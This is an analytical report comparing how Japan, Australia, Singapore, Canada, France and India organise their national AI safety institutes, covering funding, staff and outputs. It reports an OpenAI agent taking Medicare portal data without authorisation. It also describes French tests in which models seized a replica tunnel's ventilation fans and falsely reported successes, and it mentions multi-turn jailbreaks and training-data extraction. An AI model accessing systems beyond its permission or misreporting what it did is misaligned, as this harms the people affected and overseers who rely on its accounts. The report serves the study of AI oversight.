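The IPA provides only the secretariat, which does the daily work. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute, according to its July overview (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). They include the ministries for defence, health, agriculture and transport, as well as the police. A council led by the Cabinet Office considers government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee chaired by the director handles the institute's projects.

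This gives a small office unusual reach. If the institute finds that chatbots give dangerous medical advice, the health ministry already has a seat on the council and can hear about it directly rather than through the economy ministry. But twelve ministries may take a long time to agree, especially when a safety measure would conflict with one ministry's interests.

The institute calls itself the "Hub of AI Safety in Japan" and leaves most research and development to its partners. It has a partnership agreement with AIST and three other public research institutes for joint studies and advice. According to a project list from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025), AIST works on guidelines and standards. RIKEN, a large research institute for the natural sciences, studies adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make an AI system go wrong. The National Institute of Informatics (NII)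 is automating attacks that take place over several messages, because a model that refuses a dangerous request at first may comply later in the conversation.

The NII also develops fully open Japanese language models, whose inner workings any researcher can examine. This helps researchers develop test methods, although those methods may not work as well on the much more capable models from American companies.

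### A director with a second job

Akiko Murakami has led the institute since its launch and was still executive director in July 2026. She joined IBM Japan's research laboratory in 1999, later moved to its software development laboratory and went to the insurer Sompo Japan in 2021. She still works for the insurance group, whose parent company made her group chief data officer and an executive vice president in 2025, a year after the institute's launch.

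Few governments would let the head of a testing body keep a senior post in a private company. Sompo doesn't build frontier models, so Murakami has little reason to favour a particular developer. But insurers use AI and may sell cover against its failures, so they have a stake in the guidance. Her limited time is a more practical problem, because an executive with two demanding jobs can chair a committee and represent the institute abroad but can hardly supervise testing every day.

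Three deputies share the work. One, Satoshi Sekine, specializes in how computers process human language, and another, Suguru Nishimura, runs the secretariat. Some staff also hold two posts. In May 2026 the institute's chief researcher and technology lead, Kazuaki Nimura, listed a position in an AI group at the IPA as well (Nimura (2026), in *AI-IRS*). Sharing staff lets the institute use skills it could not afford full-time, but both employers may need the same person at the same time.

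After the AI law of June 2025, Japan's government drafted a national AI plan, and in December it intended to double the institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The July 2026 overview gives neither a headcount nor the share of staff on secondment, so it doesn't show how far the expansion has come.

A recruitment pamphlet that the Japan AI Safety Institute issued in December 2025 shows seven teams, with separate ones for international work, standards and the use of AI. By July there were three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. In a status report, the institute also names in-house evaluation as something to develop, so it seems to have found that it needs more testers of its own.

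### What a hub produces

The institute's most typical products are guides, such as the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives*, which is for companies that develop AI systems or offer them to customers. It lists ten things to check in a system built on a language model, including toxic output, false information, fairness, privacy, security and whether anyone can explain the system's answers. A hospital that wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions could go through the list with its supplier, decide which points matter most and agree on tests for them.

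A second guide covers red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The hospital's testers might try to get the chatbot to reveal other patients' records or recommend a dangerous dose. The guide helps them plan such attacks and use the results to improve the system.

Other guides explain how to manage data quality, appoint a chief AI officer and respond when an AI system causes an incident. A working group made up mainly of private companies has subgroups for health care and robotics, which collect examples from practice. A robotics guide is probably much better if people in the industry read it before publication.

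The institute also has an "AI safety evaluation environment". In October 2025 it set up a task force to examine how to use this environment and what functions to add. Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) came out in April.

Guides suit a coordinating institute because writing one takes only a few experts and a lot of consultation, and thousands of companies can then use it. But the government can't use a guide to find out whether a new frontier model would help someone attack a power grid. Someone has to test the model. The institute also can't make companies follow the guides.

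### Australia's branch of the industry department

The Australian government announced its institute on 25 November 2025, a week before it published a National AI Plan. The government had earlier considered a single AI act, a central regulator and an expert advisory body that would have helped develop mandatory rules. It dropped these ideas in the plan, which left existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, with technical advice from the institute.

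*Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) is a set of internal briefings from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, released under freedom of information law. It describes the institute as a branch of the department's technology policy division, with no statutory powers and no enforcement role. Only one of the institute's four planned teams would mainly test models. Of the other three, one would spot emerging risks, one would advise agencies and regulators, and one would manage relations with those bodies and track what they do about the risks.

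Even the institute's advice to businesses goes through another agency, the National AI Centre, which helps companies adopt AI. The centre turns the institute's findings into practical guidance because it already has the contacts and communication channels. This keeps two government bodies from giving companies different advice, but it also means the institute's warnings reach the public mainly through an organisation whose job is to get more people to use AI.

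The Australian institute has just under A$30 million for its first four years and A$7.9 million a year after that. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* compares this unfavourably with A$120 million a year for the British institute and A$50 million over five years for the Canadian one. Only A$3.5 million of the four-year funding was for the financial year that ended in June 2026, which leaves an average of about A$8.8 million a year for the next three years. If an employee costs A$200,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for about 44 people if nothing were spent on computing. The real number is presumably lower, and the briefings released so far do not give a staffing target.

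Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian broadcaster ABC News (2026) that the "big challenge" was to give meaningful advice with so little funding. The institute's remit makes this harder because it covers two kinds of problem, and an institute with one evaluation team cannot study both in depth. "Upstream" risks, such as dangerous biological abilities, come from what models can do and how developers train them. "Downstream" harms, such as discrimination by a hiring tool, fall on people who use AI or are affected by it.

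Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, argued for more money in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations. She wrote that the British institute gets sixteen times as much and could therefore test Anthropic's Mythos early, which Australia had no opportunity to do. Money probably helps, because a developer gains little from showing its model to people who cannot test it properly. But Britain had also started more than two years earlier and sought access from the beginning, and its larger budget did not protect it in the dispute of autumn 2026.

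### Hiring a head and starting to test

The institute recruits under the ordinary rules of the Australian public service, including selection on merit and checks on security and conflicts of interest. Officials warned ministers in November 2025 that hiring staff and buying computer systems would take several months and slow down over the summer holidays. They still expected the institute to be able to test frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026.

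The head, Kate Conroy, started in early May. The government did not announce her appointment, and the ABC learned of it from two unnamed sources before the department confirmed it. Conroy is a philosopher with a doctorate from Rutgers University, according to ASPI's *Dr S. Kate Conroy*. She had been chief scientist of a research centre for autonomous military systems and had advised the Queensland government on AI risks. She also co-wrote a framework for the use of AI in government that became the national standard in 2024.

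Like Murakami, Conroy has a second job, leading work on responsible AI for the Royal Australian Air Force as a reservist. This conflicts less with her institute role than a post at a company would, though the institute might one day have to judge the safety of AI systems the air force uses. Her experience should help with the institute's advisory work, because she knows how an agency decides whether to trust an AI system. She depends more on the people she hires for testing frontier models.

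The institute opened on 2 June (Digital Watch, *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*). In July the assistant minister responsible for it, Andrew Charlton, called it "a national testing capability" and said it was already testing frontier models with technical partners (Charlton, in *AI Safety Forum*). He did not name the models or give any results. The staff included people who had worked at UK AISI and Google DeepMind. Paul Salmon, a professor of safety science, was about to join them.

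The Australian AI Safety Institute, a new branch of the industry department, names two of its technical partners, the Australian Signals Directorate and CSIRO, the national science agency. The directorate collects foreign intelligence and defends the government's networks, so it knows far more about cyber attacks than the institute could learn in a year. CSIRO leads a project on how people can supervise and check capable AI systems, with contributions from the institute and British researchers. In May, the institute also signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts that give it access to test methods they have already tried.

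The institute's first publication was a report that the department commissioned from the Gradient Institute, an outside research organisation, on what can go wrong when AI agents from different organisations interact (GovTech Review, *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents*, 2026). One agent might pass a malicious instruction to a second, which passes it to a third, and no single company controls the whole chain. The subject suits a small institute because the work needs no access to unreleased models and few regulators have had time to think about it.

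After Charlton's speech, the legal scholar Kimberlee Weatherall argued for greater ambition (Weatherall 2026, in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*). A few months later, the government changed its mind about much of its approach for a reason that nobody at the institute had known about in July.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June, sixteen days after the institute opened, an OpenAI agent got into a government web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took information without authorisation. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, and later apologised for the breach and its slow response.

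The institute was tasked with monitoring AI harms but had no right to be told about them. A company that discovered what its agent had done could wait three months before disclosing it. A legal duty to report incidents might have solved this problem, while hiring more testers would not have. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support such a duty.

The inquiry sent early advice to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 12 October, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It recommended placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies. It also recommended that companies wanting to train models in Australia be required to give security agencies early access to new models. This would give Australia some leverage, but only over companies that want to use its data centres. Because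 the security agencies would get the access, the institute might have to learn about unreleased models from the Signals Directorate.

On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator. It would enforce legal standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, and companies that broke them would face fines. The standards would include rapid notification when a model acts against its developer's intentions (The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026)). A year earlier the same government had decided against a central regulator.

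The institute's role in this is still uncertain. Ministers could ask its evaluation team to do the technical work for the regulator, so that the government would not have to recruit the same rare specialists twice. The team would then have much more influence, but companies might give it less voluntary help. If the regulator hires its own testers instead, the institute will have to compete with it for staff. The government had also announced an Office of AI in July to coordinate its response to AI (The Citizen's *Australia to create Office of AI to shape national artificial intelligence rules* (2026)), which overlaps with the institute's work across government.

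### What the institutes can decide alone

Murakami chairs the committee that assesses the Japanese institute's projects, so she has much influence over which guide comes next or which industry gets a working group. The council under the Cabinet Office sets general policy. RIKEN and the NII employ their own researchers, so if the NII wants its researchers to build language models instead of testing them, Murakami can only try to persuade it otherwise.

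Conroy has less formal independence. She heads a branch, a post in the lowest of the three senior executive grades, and works under a division head, who answers to more senior officials and the minister. She can plan her teams' work, commission a study and have them test any model already on the market. But cyber tests that use secret intelligence depend on the Signals Directorate, and CSIRO leads the supervision project.

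Both institutes can therefore choose quite freely what to write about, but they have much less control over what they test. This limit matters most in an emergency. Suppose a developer offers early access to a model that is unusually good at cyber attacks, ten days before its release. The British institute can assign its own testers the same morning. The Japanese or Australian institute may first have to ask another agency for people, and that agency's best cyber specialists could be busy responding to an attack on a government network.

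For ordinary work, the arrangement has advantages. It costs little, and existing agencies keep their specialists, who would otherwise have to choose between their agency and the new institute. A country that does not build frontier models may also get more from good guidance for its hospitals and banks than from repeating British tests. Tim Ayres, Australia's industry minister, expects the institute to "get stronger and better over time", and a small institute can grow once its staff know what they need.

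The savings depend on how much the partners are willing to give. Staff on loan usually return to their home ministry after a few years and take much of what they learned about testing with them. The ministry gains an official who understands AI, but the institute has to train a replacement. A permanent core of perhaps ten or fifteen evaluators would help more than a larger number of borrowed staff, because they could judge the partners' work and remember why an earlier test had failed. Japan's planned expansion could provide such a core if the new posts go to testers. Australia's institute may have to compete with the new regulator for the same people.

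## Singapore and Canada: institutes run through universities and research funders

In Singapore and Canada, academics do much of the work that other government agencies do in Japan and Australia. Singapore made an existing university research centre its national AI safety institute. In Canada, a small office in the industry ministry sets the agenda and funds others to do most of the research. Both countries can therefore draw on specialists who would probably never have applied for a government job, but ministers can't easily redirect these academics when they need an answer quickly.

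### A university centre with a new title

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's government agency for digital technology and media, made the Digital Trust Centre the country's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). South Korea chose its host on the same day but took six months to open its institute. Singapore's centre had existed since 2022 and could start with its existing researchers and funding.

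The centre began with "trust technologies", which help organisations to share data safely. Two hospitals might use them to study a rare disease together without sharing patient records. The centre still does this work. IMDA and the National Research Foundation, a state research funder, pay for it through a grant of S$50 million (about US$37 million) that started in October 2022, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*.

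The grant is a poor measure of what Singapore spends on AI safety because it predates the institute by 19 months and also has to cover data-sharing research, help for businesses and the training of 100 researchers in digital trust. The figure of 100 is a training target and gives little indication of how many people test AI models. CFG noted in September 2024 that nobody had disclosed how much of the grant was left.

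IMDA is in overall charge. It develops the basic policy, represents the institute abroad and shares the technical work with the university centre. An agreement with Britain divides responsibility in the same way. GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* lists IMDA and the British technology ministry as the responsible agencies, and the Digital Trust Centre and UK AISI as the designated institutes. A foreign government can therefore settle the terms with IMDA while its own testers work with the university.

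The university gives the researchers some independence from government, though perhaps less than it seems. IMDA promotes the technology industry as well as AI safety, and it pays part of the centre's grant, so researchers who want the grant renewed have a reason to choose subjects that IMDA likes. IMDA also created the institute by giving the centre that title, which it could presumably give to another university instead.

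### Tests across languages

Singapore has made testing in several languages its speciality. In November and December 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming challenge for the Asia-Pacific region. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, more than 350 people in nine countries looked for biased stereotypes in the answers of four language models, in English and in regional languages. Local testers are important because an engineer in California may miss an insult that is obvious in Jakarta. The challenge doesn't show how often ordinary users would see such answers, because the participants were trying to make the models fail.

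To check whether a model's safeguards work equally well across languages, testers need to put the same questions to it in each language and compare the scores, but differences can be hard to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 95 out of 100 dangerous requests in English but only 85 in Telugu. Its safeguards may be weaker in Telugu, the translator may have made some requests sound more innocent, or the scoring may be wrong.

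Scoring is a particular problem because testers don't have time to read thousands of answers and often use another language model as the judge. If the judge handles Telugu poorly, it may count a polite refusal as a harmful answer. Singapore and Canada therefore studied whether such judges are consistent across languages.

Canada also contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to multilingual tests led by Singapore and Britain, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. Singapore translated local safety benchmarks with Japan, and worked with South Korea to examine whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks. For instance, an agent booking a hotel might send the hotel a traveller's entire medical file because the file was in the same folder.

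The Singaporean institute also studies emotional dependence on AI and what happens when people leave more of their thinking to it. These questions suit a university because it has psychologists as well as computer scientists and can follow the same people for years.

### Canada's office and its two research streams

François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's industry minister, told the news site The Logic at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 that he was interested in setting up an institute. On 12 November 2024 he launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (officially abbreviated CAISI, like the American centre). It received C$50 million for five years, or C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's budget.

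The office of Canada's institute, in the ministry Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) describes two research streams, one for projects proposed by researchers and one for projects chosen by the government.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) runs the first stream with C$27 million from the government. CIFAR is a research organisation that has run much of the country's AI strategy since 2017. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto and Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal have directed the programme since December 2024. They lead a council of researchers that also includes representatives of CIFAR and the National Research Council, the federal government's research organisation.

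The National Research Council runs the second stream under a memorandum with the ministry. By late 2025 the council had started 13 projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection, robot safety and the risks of autonomous AI agents. If CIFAR's money comes out of the original C$50 million, the council's projects and the ministry's office have at most C$23 million between them over five years.

At the launch, a senior official told The Logic that the government had not yet decided whether the institute would try to test models before their release. The institute has since signed a memorandum on research and testing with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. It may be easier to persuade Cohere than an American company to allow tests before release.

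### What the grants have paid for

In June 2025, CIFAR announced its first ten Catalyst Grants, which fund risky ideas that could bring large benefits. Each grant was worth C$100,000 for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). In November, CIFAR added two larger Solution Networks, in which researchers from several fields work together for longer. One studies AI-generated evidence in court, and the other studies AI models that work less well for speakers of minority dialects.

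The 12 projects received C$2.4 million in total (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). The ten small grants account for C$1 million of this, so the two networks presumably share the other C$1.4 million. In five years at this rate, CIFAR would award less than half of its C$27 million, although it announced about C$2 million more in February and March 2026.

Davidson describes several projects from the first year. In the CIPHER project, researchers are building software that helps civil society groups spot coordinated disinformation, with a person checking its findings. Mila, the AI research institute in Montréal, is developing safeguards for people who use chatbots as companions. The Vector Institute, its counterpart in Toronto, compared the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models.

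This programme is broader than the British one, and much of it concerns harms that people already experience. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reported that the co-directors had chosen to begin with known and emerging risks and leave the possible long-term threat to humanity's survival for later. But the programme's aims now include preventing the loss of human control over AI. In July 2025 the institute also signed a C$1 million partnership with UK AISI to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

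### More money and a new kind of task

In spring 2026 the Canadian institute took on a very different job, reviewing OpenAI's safety protocols. OpenAI had banned the person behind a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, from ChatGPT because of worrying conversations, but had not told the police. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, met OpenAI's chief executive in March. The company promised a report on its new systems for identifying dangerous users, and Solomon said he would ask the institute to examine the report and advise him, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. In April he said that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing its own report (Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026)).

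Staff at the Canadian institute had to read OpenAI's internal procedures and judge when a conversation with a chatbot should lead to a call to the police. This takes knowledge of law and mental health as well as AI, and the minister wanted the answer soon. A grant programme could hardly have done this in time, because OpenAI might have changed its procedures again before CIFAR had chosen a project and a professor had hired a postdoctoral researcher.

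In June the government promised the institute another C$50 million in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The money is for following emerging risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models". The amount equals the institute's entire original budget, but the government did not specify the period it covers or how it will be divided between the two streams. If most of it goes to CIFAR, Canada will get more research of the kind it already has. It would gain more from a permanent group of evaluators in the ministry or the National Research Council, because neither stream has a team that can drop its other work when a new model is released.

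The strategy also pays for about 70 more Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which are research posts at Canadian institutions (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). Some of the new chairs may work on safety, but the scheme covers AI in general.

In September Solomon pointed to a larger investment, C$150 million for the efforts of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the Université de Montréal, to build safer AI (Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026)). This is more than the institute's original budget and its new money combined. Canada evidently still prefers backing its well-known scientists to building up a large testing body in government.

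### What academics bring

A government can work with researchers through a university or a grant programme without having to recruit them. In its first year, CIFAR's programme involved more than 55 experts for C$2.4 million, or less than C$45,000 per expert. The British institute pays its most junior researchers more than that. The comparison makes Canada's programme look cheaper than it is, because universities pay the professors' salaries and most of these people presumably spend only part of their time on the project. The arrangement also lets a specialist in courtroom evidence or minority dialects help for a few months without changing jobs.

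Academics also expect to publish, and their careers depend on it. The Vector Institute's comparison of 11 models is useful to a hospital or a bank only if they can read it. In Singapore, more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met in April 2025 and agreed on priorities for safety research, which the organisers published as the Singapore Consensus. A minister would find it difficult to stop such work the way American officials paused CAISI's reports. A government can decline to renew a grant, but this takes longer and other researchers will notice.

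This freedom applies mostly to models that are already public. A developer that gives testers access to an unreleased model will want to control what they say about it, whoever employs them.

The case for training is somewhat weaker so far. The ten Catalyst Grants could support at most 20 postdoctoral researchers, and a C$100,000 grant would hardly pay two of them for a year, let alone buy much computing power. After that year, the researchers need another post. If they find it at an AI company, Canada will have trained staff for the developers it wants to test. That would still have some value, since the companies also need people who care about safety. Singapore's goal of training 100 researchers has the same weakness unless some of them stay at the centre.

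### Secrets, speed and routine work

Universities are poorly suited to handling secret information because their laboratories are open to students and visitors from many countries and few of their staff have security clearance. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share more information on AI risks, with sensitive reports going through Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States (Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026)). Officials in Ottawa can receive such reports, but a CIFAR grant holder in Toronto normally cannot. The Canadian institute could therefore learn that a model helps with a certain kind of cyber attack and be unable to tell the academics best placed to study it.

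Singapore has largely avoided this difficulty through its choice of topics. Its testers can find a stereotype in a chatbot's answer or a leak of personal data without state secrets, which they would probably need to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

How fast an institute can work depends on how its academics are organised. CIFAR announced its first grants almost seven months after the Canadian institute's launch, and each project then had a year to run. Results would come long after the 30 days of early access that the American framework allows. Singapore's centre has its own researchers and doesn't have to invite proposals for each test, so it could start much sooner. But its red-teaming challenge still ran over two months, partly because it involved so many volunteers.

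Academics are least attracted to repeating tests that somebody has already done. The first study of how models behave in Telugu may make a good paper, but repeating it for every new model will not, even though a government needs the repeated tests to see whether the safeguards are improving. Translating a benchmark, as Singapore and Japan did, is similarly unattractive because it takes a great deal of care and earns little credit.

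Canada has partly solved this by keeping joint tests with other countries in its government-directed stream, according to the Canadian AI Safety Institute. A scientist at the National Research Council can spend a month on translated prompts because it is part of the job. In Singapore, the university centre would have to hire engineers for such work and judge them by the quality of their tests rather than by their papers. Its grant could pay for them, but university engineers often lose their posts when a grant ends, and new models will still need testing after that.

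## France and India: networks of existing bodies with no separate institute

India announced an AI safety institute on 30 January 2025, and France opened one the next day. Neither government set up a new organisation for its institute. In France, four public bodies pool researchers they already employ, while in India a small office pays universities and companies to carry out projects. Japan's institute also borrows much of its expertise, but it has its own staff and director. The French network has begun testing AI models for dangerous abilities, whereas the Indian one has mostly paid for research and software tools.

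### France: two supervisors and four members

Clara Chappaz, then France's minister for AI, launched the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) ten days before the AI summit in Paris. France would have looked odd hosting the summit without an institute of its own, and setting one up as a network of existing bodies required no new law, premises or recruitment.

*Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, had proposed an authority to assess the performance and risks of the most advanced AI, beginning with an evaluation centre in 2024. It warned that France had fallen behind Britain, the United States and Singapore. INESIA has the more modest purpose of bringing together the main national bodies already working on the subject, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs*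 (2025). The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's government dossier *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) calls it a first in Europe, although Britain had opened its institute fifteen months earlier.

Two government bodies steer INESIA. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) works for the prime minister and coordinates security policy between ministries. The Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), in the economy ministry, helps French industry grow. Their aims may conflict when a test finds a serious weakness in a French model, because the SGDSN will want users to know about it and the DGE may worry about the developer's sales.

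The four members do the technical work:

| Member | Place in the state | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency | Part of the prime minister's services, under the SGDSN | Knowledge of real attacks and of the systems the state has to protect |
| Inria, the computing research institute | Public research body with its own legal personality | Researchers in computer science and mathematics |
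| LNE, the national testing laboratory | State-owned laboratory with its own legal personality | Measurement methods and experience of testing products |
| PEReN, the platform-analysis unit | Government unit attached to the DGE | Data scientists who examine online platforms and algorithms for regulators |

These bodies were already experienced. LNE had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems (LNE, 2025). Most of those systems were presumably much narrower than today's frontier models, but the laboratory's engineers knew how to design a fair test and document it. ANSSI dates from 2009, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), so it had been defending government networks for about 15 years when it joined.

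### A road tunnel, the Linux kernel and a tool called PANAME

INESIA presented its work at a research day on 7 December 2026. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes work on cyber attacks, AI agents, chemical and biological risks, and the manipulation of information. The researchers measure how much sensitive chemical and biological knowledge a model will share, and how models respond to narratives that circulate in public debate. A model that repeats a hostile government's version of a war, for example, could spread it to people who have never read that government's propaganda. The work on narratives is useful to the SGDSN because its service Viginum looks for foreign interference online.

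ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on cybersecurity the same day. *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* (Boero, 2026) reports that the tests covered flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system that most servers run), a forged signature and a replica of a road tunnel. Models took control of the replica's ventilation fans. In a real tunnel, those fans clear the smoke from a fire, so an attacker who stopped them might kill people. The French replica is a useful addition to Britain's Zero Energy range, which imitates a company's IT network, because it involves physical equipment.

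The results were mixed, and the models still reported successes that had not occurred. An attacker may waste hours on a break-in that never happened. Testers who relied on a model's own account would overestimate its ability, so they have to check whether the fans actually stopped.

A second publication that day was PANAME, a free software library for checking whether a model has memorised personal data. An AI model can store parts of the text it learned from, including names and telephone numbers, and the right prompt may extract them. Lausson (2026), in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, recalls that ChatGPT once produced such data when simply asked to repeat the word "poem". A hospital that has trained a model on patient records could use PANAME to attack its own model before anyone else does. ANSSI, Inria and PEReN made the tool with the data protection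 authority, CNIL, which does not belong to INESIA.

Inria also started a research programme on AI evaluation in September 2026, with €13.5 million to study the safety and reliability of increasingly complex systems (LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026)). The money comes from France 2030, the state's investment plan, and Inria runs the programme as the national agency for digital research programmes. The sum is more than the American centre's annual budget, though a research programme usually spreads its money over several years and many laboratories.

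For 2027, INESIA plans better evaluation methods, work on diagnosing incidents and closer technical cooperation with institutes abroad. It also wants "sovereign" skills in adversarial methods, meaning that French experts should be able to attack a model and find its weaknesses without foreign help. The dispute over British access in autumn 2026 makes this a sensible aim, but these experts would still need access to the models.

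### India: a hub that pays for projects

India's institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion; a crore is ten million). The mission pays for computing power, datasets, training, start-ups and Indian AI models. Its "Safe and Trusted AI" component received 20.46 crore rupees (about $2.5 million), which is 0.2 per cent of the total and a quarter of what the American centre gets every year.

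The information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute as a hub-and-spoke network. The hub is the mission's office, a division of the Digital India Corporation, which is a not-for-profit company under the ministry. The spokes are universities, research institutes and private partners that take on projects.

The hub chooses the subjects and publishes a call for proposals. Researchers apply, often with a company or a public agency, and a technical committee assesses the applications. The hub then pays the winners a grant and follows their progress. This resembles the Canadian programme, but CIFAR has long experience of choosing projects, and the Indian hub also has to buy graphics processors and support start-ups.

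The first call produced eight projects in October 2024, before the institute existed. The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur worked on machine unlearning, which means removing particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. IIT Roorkee worked on synthetic data, the National Institute of Technology Raipur on reducing bias, and Civic Data Labs, a non-profit, on tools for auditing algorithms. Some teams included the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body that writes technical standards and could later base one on a good method.

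A second call drew more than 400 proposals, and the mission chose five in autumn 2025. Three were for detecting deepfakes: one from IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras, one from IIT Mandi with the forensic service of Himachal Pradesh, and one from IIT Kharagpur aimed at fake voices in live calls. The fourth, from Digital Futures Lab and Karya, was a study of gender bias in language models for farming. The fifth, from the company Globals ITES and the Indian Institute of Information Technology Dharwad, was a tool for finding security weaknesses in language models.

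These are sensible subjects for India, because a fake voice on the telephone can cost a family its savings, and a farming chatbot that assumes every farmer is a man may give women worse advice. But none of the 13 projects is mainly about whether a frontier model could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, and the budget would not have allowed much testing of that kind. Even if the 13 teams had shared the whole 20.46 crore rupees equally, each would have received less than $200,000.

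### What the New Delhi summit added

The Indian government defined the institute's role more clearly in November 2025, three months before it hosted the next AI summit. Its AI governance guidelines proposed that a group of senior officials coordinate policy, a committee of experts advise them and the safety institute provide technical support. The guidelines relied on existing laws and voluntary measures, so the institute could report its findings to officials but had no power over developers.

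The AI Impact Summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. India wanted to discuss what AI could do for health, farming and education in poorer countries, and safety had a smaller part than at Bletchley. At the summit, Vaishnaw announced that leading foreign and Indian developers had voluntarily committed to share aggregated information about how people use AI and to improve tests in different languages and local settings.

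The second promise could help the Indian spokes a great deal, because India's constitution recognizes 22 languages and developers test far more in English than in most of them. A university in Chennai can judge a model's answers in Tamil better than a team in San Francisco can. However, a promise to improve such tests doesn't oblige a developer to let Indian researchers run them, or to wait for the results before releasing a model.

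France belongs to the international network of institutes. India did not join it at the summit, so Indian researchers still had no regular part in the members' joint tests.

### Who signs, who employs and who answers

INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot sign an agreement with a developer. Inria and LNE can sign for themselves, while an agreement with ANSSI or PEReN is an agreement with the French state. This complicates access to an unreleased model, because a developer would want to know exactly who may use the model and who is liable if it leaks, and the testers might have four different employers. One member could sign and bring in the others, but it would then have to accept responsibility for people it does not employ.

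Contracting is simpler for India's hub, because the Digital India Corporation is a company and can sign contracts. Sharing confidential models with the spokes is still a problem. A professor at IIT Jodhpur, for example, works for the university, so the hub would have to add a clause to the grant or arrange a separate contract before sharing a confidential model.

Each French member and each Indian spoke employs its own testers, but the centre has more control over them in France. ANSSI reports to the SGDSN, which can change its priorities, and the DGE has similar control over PEReN. Neither the SGDSN nor the DGE can simply tell an Inria researcher to drop a project. The Indian hub has even less control. It can choose a different team next time or withhold a payment, but it cannot require a university to lend it anyone for an urgent test.

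In France, the SGDSN has become the network's main public voice. Its website hosts the cyber report and the official statement on the research day, and its secretary general, Nicolas Roche, has more influence in government than the head of a small institute would. The arrangement works less well for economic questions, on which the DGE has an equal claim to speak. In India, the minister announced both the institute and the developers' commitments, and outsiders have had to treat the mission's chief executive as the institute's head.

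Nobody has a clear duty to answer for a mistake. Suppose the French cyber report had underestimated a model's capabilities, and a tunnel operator had put off an expensive security upgrade because of it. ANSSI answers to the prime minister through the SGDSN, PEReN works under the economy ministry, and Inria has its own president and board. Each could reasonably say the error was in another author's part of the work. A French parliamentary committee could summon all of them, but it would first have to find out who ran the test. In India, the minister answers to Parliament for the programme, and the university answers for its research. It is unclear who would answer if the hub relied on a spoke's faulty tool to advise another ministry.

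### Speed, duplication and ownership

Supporters of a network say it can start at once because the experts already have jobs, laboratories and security clearances. On 7 February 2025, a week after INESIA's launch, ANSSI presented a paper on the cyber risks of AI that Inria, LNE and PEReN had co-signed, along with 19 international partners and two other French bodies, CNIL and the defence ministry's AI agency. Getting so many organisations to agree on a text must have taken more than a week, so the French bodies had evidently been working together before INESIA gave their cooperation a name.

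The institute's own results took much longer. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) treats the publications of December 2026 as INESIA's first, 22 months after the launch. The British institute, which had to hire most of its testers, published its first results on AI models about six months after it opened. The comparison is a little unfair to France because Britain spent far more money. Still, a network that starts in a day may need nearly two years to produce a joint test, because its researchers have other work and nobody's career depends on the network's success. India's first eight projects were under way before the institute was announced, so they are little evidence of how fast the network can work.

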